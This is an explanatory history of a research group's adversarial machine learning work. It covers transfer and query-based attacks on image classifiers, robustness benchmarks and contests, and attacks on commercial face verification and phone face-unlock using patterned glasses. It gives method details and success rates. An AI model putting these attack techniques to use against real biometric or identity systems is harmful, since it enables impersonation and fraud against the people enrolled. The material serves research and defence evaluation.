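The group's first major transfer attack after MI-FGSM targeted defences from the contest. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) first mapped the image regions that most influence a classifier's answer. Ordinary classifiers relied on similar regions, but defended classifiers relied on different ones. An adversarial example fitted closely to an ordinary surrogate model might therefore fail to fool a defended model because it changes the wrong parts of the image.

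Their solution was to make an example that still works when someone shifts the image slightly. The attack looks for the permitted change that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\bigl(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y\bigr)$$

where $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that shift. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way there are 225 versions of the image, so a direct approach needs 225 gradients at every step.

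A shortcut reduces this to one. Convolutional networks respond in much the same way to an object wherever it appears, so Dong and colleagues assume that a slightly shifted image has nearly the same gradient as the original. They can then compute a single gradient, shift copies of it back by the corresponding amounts, and take the weighted sum:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x, y)\bigr) = W * \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

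The right-hand side convolves the gradient with $W$, a small grid of weights called a kernel. This blurs the gradient before the attack uses it. For a row of three pixels with gradients 3, −1 and 2, and weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle value becomes 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75. FGSM would have lowered that pixel, but the blurred version raises it along with its neighbours. Blurring makes the perturbation smoother, and any gradient-based attack can use the same method.

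To check the assumption, they shifted 1,000 images by up to ten pixels and found that the loss changed only gradually. This only partly supports the assumption, because two images can have similar losses and quite different gradients. A simpler explanation may be that blurring helps because many defences remove fine-grained noise but leave smooth patterns alone. Sharma and colleagues had already blurred gradients in their entry to CAAD 2018, where Dong and Pang also competed. The translation-invariant paper does not cite Sharma's, so the two teams may have found the method separately.

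The experiments closely followed the 2017 contest. They used 1,000 of its images, a perturbation limit of ε = 16 and ten steps, with four ordinary classifiers as surrogates. The eight targets included the contest's top three defences. The table gives success rates with and without smoothing for MI-FGSM and for DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image.

| Attack | TSAIL (HGD) | iyswim | Anil Thomas | Average of eight defences |
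|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.6% | 32.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| MI-FGSM, smoothed | 73.3% | 68.3% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| DIM | 57.7% | 51.7% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| DIM, smoothed | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.1% | 82.0% |

Within eighteen months of winning, the group could fool its own winning defence more than 80% of the time, without access to the defence's weights and without using any defended model as a surrogate. Smoothing hardly helped against one defence, which compresses the image as a JPEG file. It raised DIM's success rate from 82.5% to 83.4%.

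The kernel's shape and size also mattered. Smoothed DIM examples made on Inception v3 fooled HGD 24.1% of the time when all shifts had equal weight and 38.3% when the weights followed a Gaussian curve. The success rate rose until the kernel reached 15 by 15 pixels, then levelled off. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), which also combines transfer with queries, ranks the smoothed momentum attack among the best transfer attacks of its time.

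### Adding queries

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) combined transfer attacks with queries to the target model. Without queries, an attacker can't correct a transfer attack when the surrogate model gives the wrong direction. Querying the target lets the attacker test directions, but testing them blindly takes many queries.

They assume that the attacker can see the target's loss on each query. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by nudging the image in $q$ random directions $u_i$ and observing how the loss $f$ changes:

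$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x+\sigma u_i, y) - f(x, y)}{\sigma}\, u_i$$

where σ is a small number. This is the random gradient-free method, or RGF. Each query measures the slope in one direction, while an image of the size used for ImageNet has about 270,000 values, so fifty queries give a very poor estimate. Cheng and colleagues therefore tilt the random directions towards the surrogate's gradient $v$, scaled to length 1:

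$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is a random direction perpendicular to $v$, also of length 1, and λ sets how heavily the attack relies on the surrogate. They call the method P-RGF, where the P stands for "prior-guided".

The best λ depends on α, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's true one. With $D$ values in the image, they prove that it is

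$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \frac{1}{D+2q-2} \\[4pt] \frac{(1-\alpha^2)\left(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\right)}{2\alpha^2 Dq-\alpha^4 D(D+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between} \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \frac{2q-1}{D+2q-2} \end{cases}$$

For $D$ = 270,000 and $q$ = 50, the attack should ignore the surrogate if α is below about 0.002 and rely on it completely if α is above about 0.019. A similarity of 0.019 is close to zero on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but in so many dimensions it is more useful than fifty random queries. The attacker does not know α but can estimate it with a few queries, one along $v$ and ten in random directions to estimate the size of the gradient.

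Cheng and colleagues used ResNet-152 as the surrogate and allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. They limited the total length of the change to what it would be if every pixel value moved by about 8 out of 255. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Target | RGF | P-RGF |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 97.7% (1,309) | 98.1% (745) |
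| VGG-16 | 99.8% (749) | 99.6% (331) |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% (673) | 99.6% (265) |
| iyswim's random resizing | 19.5% (3,259) | 60.4% (2,153) |
| HGD | 50.3% (3,569) | 51.4% (2,858) |

The surrogate reduced queries by the largest proportion on ResNet-50, the target most like it, where the average fell by about 61%. It barely raised the success rate against HGD, even though the attack used the smoothed gradients from the translation-invariant paper. Restricting the random directions to coarse, blocky patterns helped far more, raising the success rate against HGD from 50.3% to 83.7% without a surrogate. Adding the surrogate raised it to 89.6%.

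P-RGF would have broken the rules of the 2017 contest, which allowed no queries. It is closer to Cheng and Dong's entry to the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which also combined transfer with queries. Brunner and colleagues had also used surrogate gradients to guide their queries, and Cheng and colleagues mention a "similar but independent" method from general optimisation research. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020), by another group, keeps P-RGF but replaces the smoothed momentum gradient with one computed from several of the surrogate's internal layers, which proved a better guide in every case tested.

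### Rethinking the ensemble

The winning attack averaged the logits of its surrogate models. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues, including Dong, Su and Zhu, asked what an attacker with only a few surrogates should look for instead.

Suppose the attacker wants to minimise a loss that is low when a model is wrong. Near model $i$'s closest optimum $p_i$, the best nearby adversarial example for that model, the loss is roughly

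$$L(f_i(p_i), y) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^{\top} H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

where the matrix $H_i$ describes how sharply the loss curves. Chen and colleagues argue that there is little room to improve the first term. If a model's curvature is unrelated to its distance from $x$, they can bound the average of the product in the second term:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i(x-p_i)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\|H_i\|_F\bigr]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\bigr]$$

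A good adversarial example should therefore lie close to every model's optimum, in a region where the loss is flat. The group calls such a point a common weakness of the models. They assume without proof that curvature and distance are unrelated, so the bound helps in designing attacks but does not guarantee that they will transfer.

Their Common Weakness Attack, or CWA, treats the two conditions separately. Each iteration starts with a small step that makes the example less adversarial. An example that can recover from this step is more likely to lie in a flat region. The attack then takes a small step along each surrogate's gradient in turn. Taking these steps in sequence favours directions that the surrogates' gradients share. Finally, the attack adds the net movement to a running sum, as MI-FGSM does with gradients, and moves each pixel according to the sum's sign.

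Chen and colleagues tested 31 models on the contest's 1,000 images, again with ε = 16 and ten steps. With six surrogates, MI-FGSM fooled HGD 76.2% of the time, and its CWA version did so 95.6% of the time. Combining CWA with a stronger base attack raised the rate to 98.7%. Each CWA iteration takes about twice as much computation as one of MI-FGSM, but CWA with five iterations still beat the other attacks with ten.

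Some of the other results depended on favourable surrogates. The tests placed iyswim's random resizing and several other defences in front of a ResNet-50, and the surrogates included an ordinary ResNet-50. Success rates near 100% there show that the defences add little protection when the attacker has a very similar classifier, but not how the attack would do against an unfamiliar one. HGD was a fairer test because it protected a different type of network. Against adversarially trained models, CWA also gained up to 40 percentage points over earlier methods, but two of the surrogates were adversarially trained models from the same families as many of the targets.

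Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) criticise this kind of test more broadly in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*. Attackers often know which dataset the target model was trained on and how many classes it has, and Jalwana and colleagues find that this knowledge inflates transfer scores. The criticism also applies to the 2017 contest, since every entrant knew that the defences sorted images into ImageNet's categories.

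Outside researchers have also worked on the theory of ensembles. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) splits transfer error into two parts, one that depends on how strongly an example fools the surrogates and one that depends on how much the surrogates differ. An attacker cannot freely improve both. This helps explain why adding surrogates has reliably helped since 2017, while cleverer ways of combining a fixed set have had mixed results in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

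### The contest as a test bed

All three of these papers used defences from the 2017 contest as targets.

| Paper | Contest defences attacked | Images | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-invariant attack, 2019 | HGD, iyswim, Anil Thomas | 1,000 from the contest | None |
| Transfer prior, 2019 | HGD, iyswim | 1,000 from ImageNet | Up to 10,000 per image |
| Common Weakness Attack, 2023 | HGD, iyswim | 1,000 from the contest | None in the classifier tests |

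The contest clearly influenced how the group measured progress. Winning probably mattered less to this than the release of the images and code, because groups that had not won used them too. Xie and colleagues had attacked the same three defences in 2018, and Tao and colleagues were still using the contest's images in 2026. The group had easy access to HGD because it had built it, but anyone could download the released models.

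### Where the team members went

After the doctorate, Dong stayed at Tsinghua as a postdoctoral researcher and became an assistant professor in its College of AI in February 2025, according to Tsinghua University. By then Dong's interests were moving towards the safety of large generative models. In 2025, papers on other security and safety topics outnumbered those on robustness for the first time.

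Pang also finished a doctorate in 2022 and joined Sea AI Lab, a company research group. dblp lists two robustness papers by Pang from 2023, one of which shows that better diffusion models improve adversarial training. Du, the co-author of the June 2017 paper, also worked on the diffusion paper. Pang has since turned to other subjects, and the 2026 papers in ML Anthology's *Pang, Tianyu* include studies of video, reasoning and optimisers.

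Liao and Liang did not co-author any of Dong's robustness papers after 2018. They may have continued in the field with other people, but their part in this collaboration seems to have ended with the contest write-up.

Hu's group continued to work on adversarial examples but turned to physical-world attacks on person detectors, which are programs that find people in camera images. Its attacks include clothing with printed patterns that make a detector miss the wearer. The contest's methods are of limited use for this. A perturbation with a budget of 16 would be invisible to a camera filming a moving, folded shirt, so the pattern has to be bold. It also has to work from many angles and distances, and the attacker prints it once and cannot recompute it for each image.

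Zhu's side did more work on digital transfer, but it also worked on physical-world attacks. Dong's six physical-world papers, which include work on altered 3D objects and attacks on face recognition, date from 2022 onwards. Zhu co-wrote four of them, and Xingxing Wei, a former postdoctoral researcher with Zhu who now works at Beihang University, co-wrote three. Chen and colleagues also used CWA to design a patch that hides people from detectors. The patch reduced eight detectors' average precision, a standard measure of how well they find objects, to 9.85%. A patch made by simply averaging two models' losses reduced it to 31.48%. Hu and Dong worked together again in 2024 on adversarial images that a generator produces from text.

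### What the record can show about cause

A before-and-after comparison can't easily isolate the effect of the win, because much else changed at the same time. Dong and Pang were just starting out, so they had almost no earlier publications. The field was also expanding, and several of the group's best ideas had close parallels in the work of Sharma, Brunner, Xie and their colleagues. Runners-up and newcomers were solving the same problems, so Zhu's group would probably have worked on some of them without a win.

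The group also seems to have had funding before the contest. The lung-scan paper and both 2019 attack papers acknowledge the same two grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which probably date from 2016, judging by their serial numbers. The attack papers also thank companies, including Intel, Siemens and Nvidia in the paper on the translation-invariant attack, and JP Morgan and Nvidia in the one on the transfer prior. The acknowledgements give no reasons for this support, though a well-known win may have made sponsors easier to find.

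Zhu's group released a robustness paper in June, before the contest opened, so earlier interest is the strongest rival explanation for Zhu's later robustness work. It explains the group's many defences better than its transfer attacks, because the June paper was about detection. The group's move into transfer attacks coincided with the contest, and its translation-invariant attack builds directly on MI-FGSM, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. The group would probably have built on MI-FGSM even if it had not won.

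Hu's move into adversarial research is harder to explain by earlier interest. Hu, Liao and Liang were working on lung scans earlier in 2017, and the contest appears to have prompted the change. Only Hu's group is known to have continued in the field. It later attacked person detectors in the physical world, a problem outside the contest's three tracks.

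## The benchmarks and contests the group went on to build

In December 2019, several members of the team that won the 2017 contest, including Dong, Pang and Zhu, released a benchmark for attacks and defences. The builders of a benchmark choose the methods themselves instead of ranking whatever people submit by a deadline. They run every method under the same conditions and publish the results for others to compare against. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers tested most new defences against only a few attacks and reported the results with measures that were too simple. Their two examples of such measures both came from contests. One was accuracy at a chosen ε, the kind of measure under which the team had won in 2017, and for this they cited Kurakin and colleagues' report on that contest. The other, from the 2018 Adversarial Vision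 Challenge, was the median size of the smallest change that fools a model.

### The 2020 benchmark

The final version appeared in 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models, half for CIFAR-10 and half for ImageNet. The 15 attacks use only 12 algorithms, because three are counted as both white-box and transfer attacks. Two of the 16 models are ordinary classifiers without a defence.

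The group specified a threat model for every test, covering the attacker's goal, the changes allowed and what the attacker knows. The attack is either targeted or non-targeted, and the limit applies either to the change in each pixel value or to the total length of the change. The attacker may have the target model's weights, have only a surrogate model, or be able to query the target, which returns either its probabilities or only the predicted label. The 2017 contest had covered only attackers who used surrogates under a per-pixel limit.

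The benchmark includes several methods from the contest, among them the MI-FGSM attack, iyswim's random resizing defence and an Inception v3 network with ensemble adversarial training. The group also tested Pang's diverse ensemble and Dong's attack on face recognition systems that return only a label. HGD, the winning defence, is absent. Its failure against white-box attacks does not explain the omission, because Dong and colleagues deliberately included other broken defences to see how they behaved under different threat models.

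They mention denoising only in a list of image-cleaning defences that can distort or hide their gradients and that adaptive attacks can evade. Dong's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021), repeats this diagnosis, but the diagnosis does not fit HGD because its gradients were intact.

### Curves in place of a single score

Most papers reported a defence's accuracy under an attack for one value of the perturbation budget ε. The benchmark's main novelty was to plot that accuracy for all values. To do this, Dong and colleagues searched for the smallest ε at which the attack fools the classifier on each image.

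Two such curves can cross. Suppose an attack needs ε = 9 to fool Defence A on each image, but needs only ε = 4 to fool Defence B on half the images and ε = 30 on the other half. A's score then falls from 100% at ε = 8 to zero at ε = 16, while B scores 50% at both.

The paper's example compares standard adversarial training with TRADES, a variant designed to balance accuracy on clean images against robustness. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, I-FGSM left the standard model with 48.3% accuracy and TRADES with 56.8%. The median change needed to fool them was about 7.7 for the standard model and 9.4 for TRADES, so TRADES did better on both of the older measures. TRADES was still more accurate at ε = 13, but less accurate than the standard model at ε = 38.

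This shows that a ranking can depend on ε, although it matters little in practice here because the two models swap places where neither defence works well. Both were trained for ε = 8, and at ε = 13 the attack already fools each of them on more than half the images.

The curves also compare two trained networks rather than the training methods themselves. A small change in weight decay had flipped the ranking of these two methods, and Pang warned that overlooked training settings could distort "public benchmarks" in particular. The networks may also have differed in size. Dong's thesis lists a 28-layer network for standard adversarial training and a 34-layer one for TRADES, while the 2019 paper lists 34 layers for both.

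A second type of curve plots accuracy against the strength of the attack, measured in iterations or queries. Dong and colleagues count a defence that lasts until the hundredth iteration as more resistant than one that fails at the tenth, even if both end at zero accuracy. The difference matters little to a white-box attacker, since extra iterations take only computing time. It matters more for queries because, as Dong points out in the thesis, an attacker may have to pay for each query, and a large number may alert the system's operator.

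Another chapter of the thesis combines results from different attacks, which neither type of curve does, using the all-or-nothing rule that Xie and colleagues had used on HGD. Dong applied the rule to CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8, using six white-box attacks. One defence, feature scattering, kept 68.8% accuracy against 100 steps of projected gradient descent but only 37.5% against an attack on its internal features. Under the 2017 contest's averaging rule, feature scattering would have won on these six attacks, with 64.3% against 51.6% for standard adversarial training. Under the all-or-nothing rule the order reversed, with 37.4% for feature scattering and 48.3% for standard adversarial training.

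### What the tests found

The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of five of the models, with ε = 8 for the attacks. NES and NATTACK can only query the model, up to 20,000 times per image. NES estimates the gradient from small random changes to the image, while NATTACK learns a distribution of changes likely to fool the model.

| Model | Clean images | FGSM | I-FGSM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
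| No defence | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| Pang's diverse ensemble | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

Adversarially trained models were the most robust overall. They also resisted image changes bounded by the L2 norm, which their training had not covered. The feature-denoising network by Xie and colleagues, which also uses adversarial training, was the most robust model against white-box attacks on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images and required a lot of computation.

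Defences that add randomness did best against query-based attacks. The random self-ensemble, which injects noise into the network and averages its predictions, beat both adversarially trained models against NES. On ImageNet, iyswim's random resizing was one of the two strongest defences against query-based attacks in most cases. Dong and colleagues explain that random outputs make the attacker's gradient estimates unreliable. But much of this apparent resistance was due to a weakness of NES, since NATTACK, which has the same access to the model, cut the random self-ensemble's accuracy from 79.7% to 48.6%, level with standard adversarial training.

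The white-box attack on Pang's ensemble must have been running below its full strength. An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one who can only send queries, yet I-FGSM, which uses the weights, left the ensemble with 12.2% accuracy, while NATTACK, which only sends queries, left it with 2.4%. For the two adversarially trained models, the two attacks gave accuracies within about a point of each other. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues cut the ensemble's accuracy to 0% with about a third of this budget. Dong and colleagues had used the same attack settings for every defence, which keeps the comparison even but leaves out the tuning that a particular defence may require.

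Momentum improved transfer attacks on ImageNet, as it had in 2017, but on CIFAR-10 MI-FGSM was no better than I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger images make it easier for I-FGSM to overfit the surrogate. The difference may also come from the surrogates themselves, since they used an ordinary ResNet-152 on ImageNet but TRADES for almost every target on CIFAR-10. Examples made on TRADES transferred so poorly that the undefended network kept 70.3% accuracy against I-FGSM, about the same as the 70.2% for standard adversarial training. With attacks that weak, the CIFAR-10 transfer test could hardly separate good defences from bad ones or show whether momentum helped.

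### From RealSafe to ARES

The group wrote its own software to run these tests. Dong and colleagues said that each existing library included fewer than ten of their 15 attacks, and that none could draw both types of curve. In the CVPR slides *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues call the software RealSafe. The version in the slides supported 11 attacks and came with the 16 models ready to use.

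RealSafe became ARES, short for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety. An ARES installation page by thu-ml, the group's GitHub account, describes the same 15 attacks and 16 defences as RealSafe and asks users to cite the same paper. The repository dates from March 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The French-led benchmark *RoBIC* used the name ARES in February 2021, so the change probably came within a year of the release. RealAI sells a product called RealSafe, which may be why the group chose another name.

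The library's topic labels include both MI-FGSM and HGD, so it preserves more of the 2017 contest than the benchmark paper does. A later version, thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, added object detection and tools for training robust models. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the last update as October 2023.

### The 2021 contest

In 2021 TSAIL and Alibaba Security, a division of the Chinese technology company, organised a contest for a workshop at CVPR. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) say in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* that incomplete and incorrect testing was holding back work on robust models. They wanted entrants to invent white-box attacks that would reveal the worst-case robustness of existing defences. Entrants wrote their attacks for ARES and submitted them through Alibaba's contest platform, TianChi.

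| | 2017 contest | 2021 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | Attacks and defences | Attacks only |
| Attacker's access | No weights, no queries | Weights, through gradients |
| Targets | Other teams' defences | 15 models chosen by the organisers |
| Budget (ε) | 4, 8, 12 or 16 | 8 on CIFAR-10, 4 on ImageNet |
| Computing limit | 500 seconds per 100 images | Under 100 gradients per image on average |
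| Score for an attack | Average success over all defences | Average success over all models |
| Prize money | None | $100,000 advertised |

The organisers accepted only adversarially trained models as targets. They reasoned that these were the best defences available, gave the same answer every time and had usable gradients. This excluded most of the ideas that had done well in 2017, including random resizing and the plain denoiser.

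More than 1,600 teams took part. In the first stage they attacked 15 known models, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. The top 100 teams then attacked 15 secret models, and the top 20 had their attacks run on the same models with 10,000 images for each. Seven of the secret models came from the Tsinghua group, including five from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, so the final ranking depended heavily on how well an attack worked against that group's training methods.

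The secrecy was meant to produce general attacks that would work on any new model of this kind. Brendel and colleagues had taken the opposite approach in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attacks and defences could adapt to each other over time. A general attack is more convenient for a benchmark because the operators can run it on each new defence without redesigning it, but it is also more likely to miss a weakness specific to one model.

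The score was still an average, calculated as in 2017 but over the organisers' 15 models. In 2019 the group had criticised DeepSec, another team's testing platform, partly for averaging a defence's accuracy over several attacks. Averaging an attack's success over several models is easier to justify, since the organisers wanted an attack that would work widely, but it can still hide a model on which the attack fails.

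The computing limit moved the contest further from its stated aim. The third-placed team, S3L, found that about half the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, so the remaining 10% decided the ranking. Success depended on using the permitted gradients on those images. S3L first tried each image with a larger budget and dropped those it still could not attack successfully. The winning team, green hand, also skipped images that looked difficult. A researcher looking for a defence's true worst case would instead keep working on the difficult images.

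Green hand finished with 51.104% and the sixth-placed team with 50.887%, a gap of about 325 successes out of 150,000. Momentum played a small part in the score of the fourth-placed team, BorderLine, which reported what each component added in the first stage. Projected gradient descent alone scored 46.18. Starting from points chosen to vary the model's output raised that to 51.76, and aiming at a different wrong label on each restart raised it to 52.09. Adding MI-FGSM's momentum raised it to 52.23, a gain of 0.14.

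The contest did more to speed up the testing of defences than to change the results. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an attack that its designers entered in the contest. They compared it with AutoAttack, another group's standard set of attacks from 2020. On five of the CIFAR-10 models they tested, measured accuracy was only 0.05 to 0.10 percentage points lower than with AutoAttack. But their attack needed only about an eleventh as many passes through the network and about a sixth as many gradient computations.

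After their contest, the organisers set up a public benchmark with the top five attacks and several older ones, including MI-FGSM with 100 steps. Anyone could upload a new attack or defence. The organisers' report does not cite the report on the 2017 contest or present the new event as its successor. Competing in 2017 probably made it easier for them to run a contest, but they gave the failures of published defences as their reasons for doing so.

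### ARES-Bench and the move to generative models

The group's next large benchmark, ARES-Bench, tested models on unusual images as well as adversarial attacks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used it to evaluate 55 ImageNet models with white-box attacks, transfer attacks and ten sets of unattacked images. Three of the sets resemble ordinary ImageNet photographs. The other seven differ from the training data and include sketches, cartoons, blurred pictures and objects seen from unusual angles.

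One of the seven, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The usual score divides a model's error rate on each type of corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results:

$$\text{mCE}(C) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\frac{\text{CE}(C,j)}{\text{CE}(\text{AlexNet},j)}$$

where $\text{CE}(C,j)$ is the share of images that classifier $C$ gets wrong under corruption $j$. The division stops the harshest corruptions from dominating the average. A model that gets 40% of images wrong where AlexNet gets 80% wrong scores 0.5 on that type. Liu and colleagues also plotted accuracy against severity, which extends the 2020 curves to natural damage.

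Their clearest argument for curves comes from a disagreement between two other teams. One had found transformers more robust to attack than convolutional networks, the older standard design, and the other had found no advantage. Liu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the teams' different values of ε. This is a better case for curves than the crossing in the 2020 paper, because the choice of ε had led researchers to opposite conclusions on a question they cared about.

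In ARES-Bench, adversarial training worked better on transformers than on convolutional networks. The best design, the Swin Transformer, kept more than 60% accuracy at ε = 4. But for a given design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of the image sets that differ from the training data. Training on more data beforehand, by contrast, improved robustness to natural changes. A buyer who looked only at attack results could therefore choose a model that is less accurate in fog or at an odd camera angle. The 2017 contest could not have revealed this trade-off because it tested defences only on attacked images.

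By 2024 the group was also building benchmarks for generative models, and it presented two at NeurIPS that year. MultiTrust tests language models that accept images as well as text for truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. T2VSafetyBench tests whether text-to-video models will produce harmful footage. These projects draw little on the methods of the 2017 contest, because small changes to pixels matter to only part of MultiTrust and are not the subject of T2VSafetyBench.

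### Benchmarks built without the win

Other researchers were building the same kinds of tools. The libraries that Dong and colleagues compared with their own include CleverHans, first released in 2016. Kurakin and Goodfellow, who later organised the contest, helped write it. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* separately proposed robustness curves in August 2019, four months before the Tsinghua benchmark, which does not cite it. At Bielefeld University, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) then used the curves in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* to show that single-value measures miss properties needed for a reliable comparison.

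The closest parallel is RobustBench, a public leaderboard released in October 2020 by researchers at the University of Tübingen, EPFL and Princeton University. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) give much the same reason as the Tsinghua group for building a benchmark, which is that faulty testing tends to make defences look stronger than they are. RobustBench uses one standard test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and one uses only queries to the model.

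RobustBench and the 2020 Tsinghua benchmark reflect different compromises. Croce and colleagues restrict which types of model may enter RobustBench, so that the standard test is reasonably reliable, and report a single accuracy for each model at a fixed ε. This makes results easy to compare and the leaderboard easy to extend, and it grew to more than 120 models. The Tsinghua group covered more threat models and reported full accuracy curves, but for only 16 models and with weaker white-box attacks. Liu and colleagues call RobustBench "widely used" and object mainly that it concentrates on adversarially trained models under a single test.

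A standard test, like a tournament, can show that a defence is weak but cannot prove that it is strong. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao and colleagues built a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts and searches for a combination suited to each defence. For 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. For the other 14, it did about as well or slightly better. A leaderboard can therefore be roughly right about most defences and badly wrong about a few, and readers cannot tell which from the scores.

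It is hard to argue that the group needed the 2017 win to take up benchmarking, because a team without such a win identified the same problem within a year and built RobustBench, which is more widely used than the group's benchmark. Dong's thesis attributes the benchmark to the cycle in which new attacks broke published defences, illustrated with a diagram that includes HGD's paper. It does not mention the contest among the reasons. The contest had a clearer influence on the benchmark's details. It supplied some of the methods the group tested and an example of the kind of scoring the group wanted to replace.

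## Tests on face recognition, phones and chatbots in use

The models in the Tsinghua group's benchmarks were public, so anyone could examine a target after attacking it. A company that sells face recognition or runs a chatbot usually keeps its model private, and it may have added defences that outsiders don't know about. The group and RealAI attacked several such products between 2019 and 2023, and their figures describe the products as they were then.

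### Face recognition that answers yes or no

A face verification system compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. Dong, Su and colleagues studied attacks on such systems in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019). Their attacker sees only the system's decision, with no access to its weights or scores and no surrogate model. In an impersonation attack, the attacker alters a photograph of one person until the system accepts it as someone else.

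MI-FGSM starts from a clean image and changes it until a model fails. The face attack works in the opposite direction, starting from a photograph of the target person that the system already accepts and gradually making it look more like the photograph the attacker wants to submit. It keeps a change only if the system still accepts the result. The attack therefore never fails outright, and its quality depends on how visibly the image still differs from the attacker's photograph when the queries run out.

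Random steps rarely help because the face images had 37,632 values each, and in so many dimensions a random step is almost perpendicular to the direction the attacker wants. Dong and colleagues prove that the chance of a useful step shrinks with the square of the number of values. Their attack therefore biases each step towards the attacker's photograph, searches a coarser version of the image, and favours areas where earlier steps worked. It identifies these areas from a record of successful steps that gives older ones less weight. The record resembles momentum but comes from an older family of evolutionary search methods.

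They compared the attack with two existing ones on three research models and on Tencent's commercial online face verification service. The table gives the typical change to each pixel value (the root mean square, on a scale of 0 to 255) for impersonation with up to 10,000 queries.

| Target | Evolutionary attack | Boundary attack | Optimisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 1.4 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
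| CosFace | 1.0 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| ArcFace | 1.6 | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| Tencent's service | 13 | 33 | 33 |

The new attack beat the others everywhere, but on Tencent's service it needed a change 8 to 13 times as large as on the research models. Testing only research models would have made the commercial product look far easier to fool than it was. The paper does not explain the gap. Tencent may have used a better model, or larger images may have slowed the search.

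The commercial test was also small, using ten pairs of photographs compared with 500 for each research model. Tencent's service returns a similarity score, and Dong and colleagues chose the cut-off themselves, counting any score above 90 as a match. A bank with a stricter cut-off would have been harder to fool. But an attacker could have used the score itself, which the researchers ignored.

Dong did most of this work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab, where three of the co-authors worked. The attack used only queries, so this connection may not have helped it. But the connection is a simpler explanation than the contest for why the group turned to face recognition and chose this target.

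### The glasses that unlocked 19 phones

In January 2021, RealAI announced that a tester wearing patterned glasses could unlock other people's phones. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reported that the company tried 20 phones and unlocked all but one, an iPhone 11, within 15 minutes. The other 19 were Android phones from the five biggest Chinese brands, ranging from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. RealAI had computed the pattern from a photograph of the person it wanted to impersonate. The team also passed face checks in some government and financial apps and opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

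Kang does not name the Android models, apps or banks, describe the algorithm, or give a count of failed attempts or participants. It is also unclear whether the 15 minutes covers one phone or all 19. RealAI warned that releasing the algorithm would make such attacks much easier, which is a reason for some of the secrecy, but without these details nobody outside the company can check the result. According to a less reliable account, BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, the team registered the same face on every phone. If so, all 19 successes were against one person's face, and another face might have given a different count.

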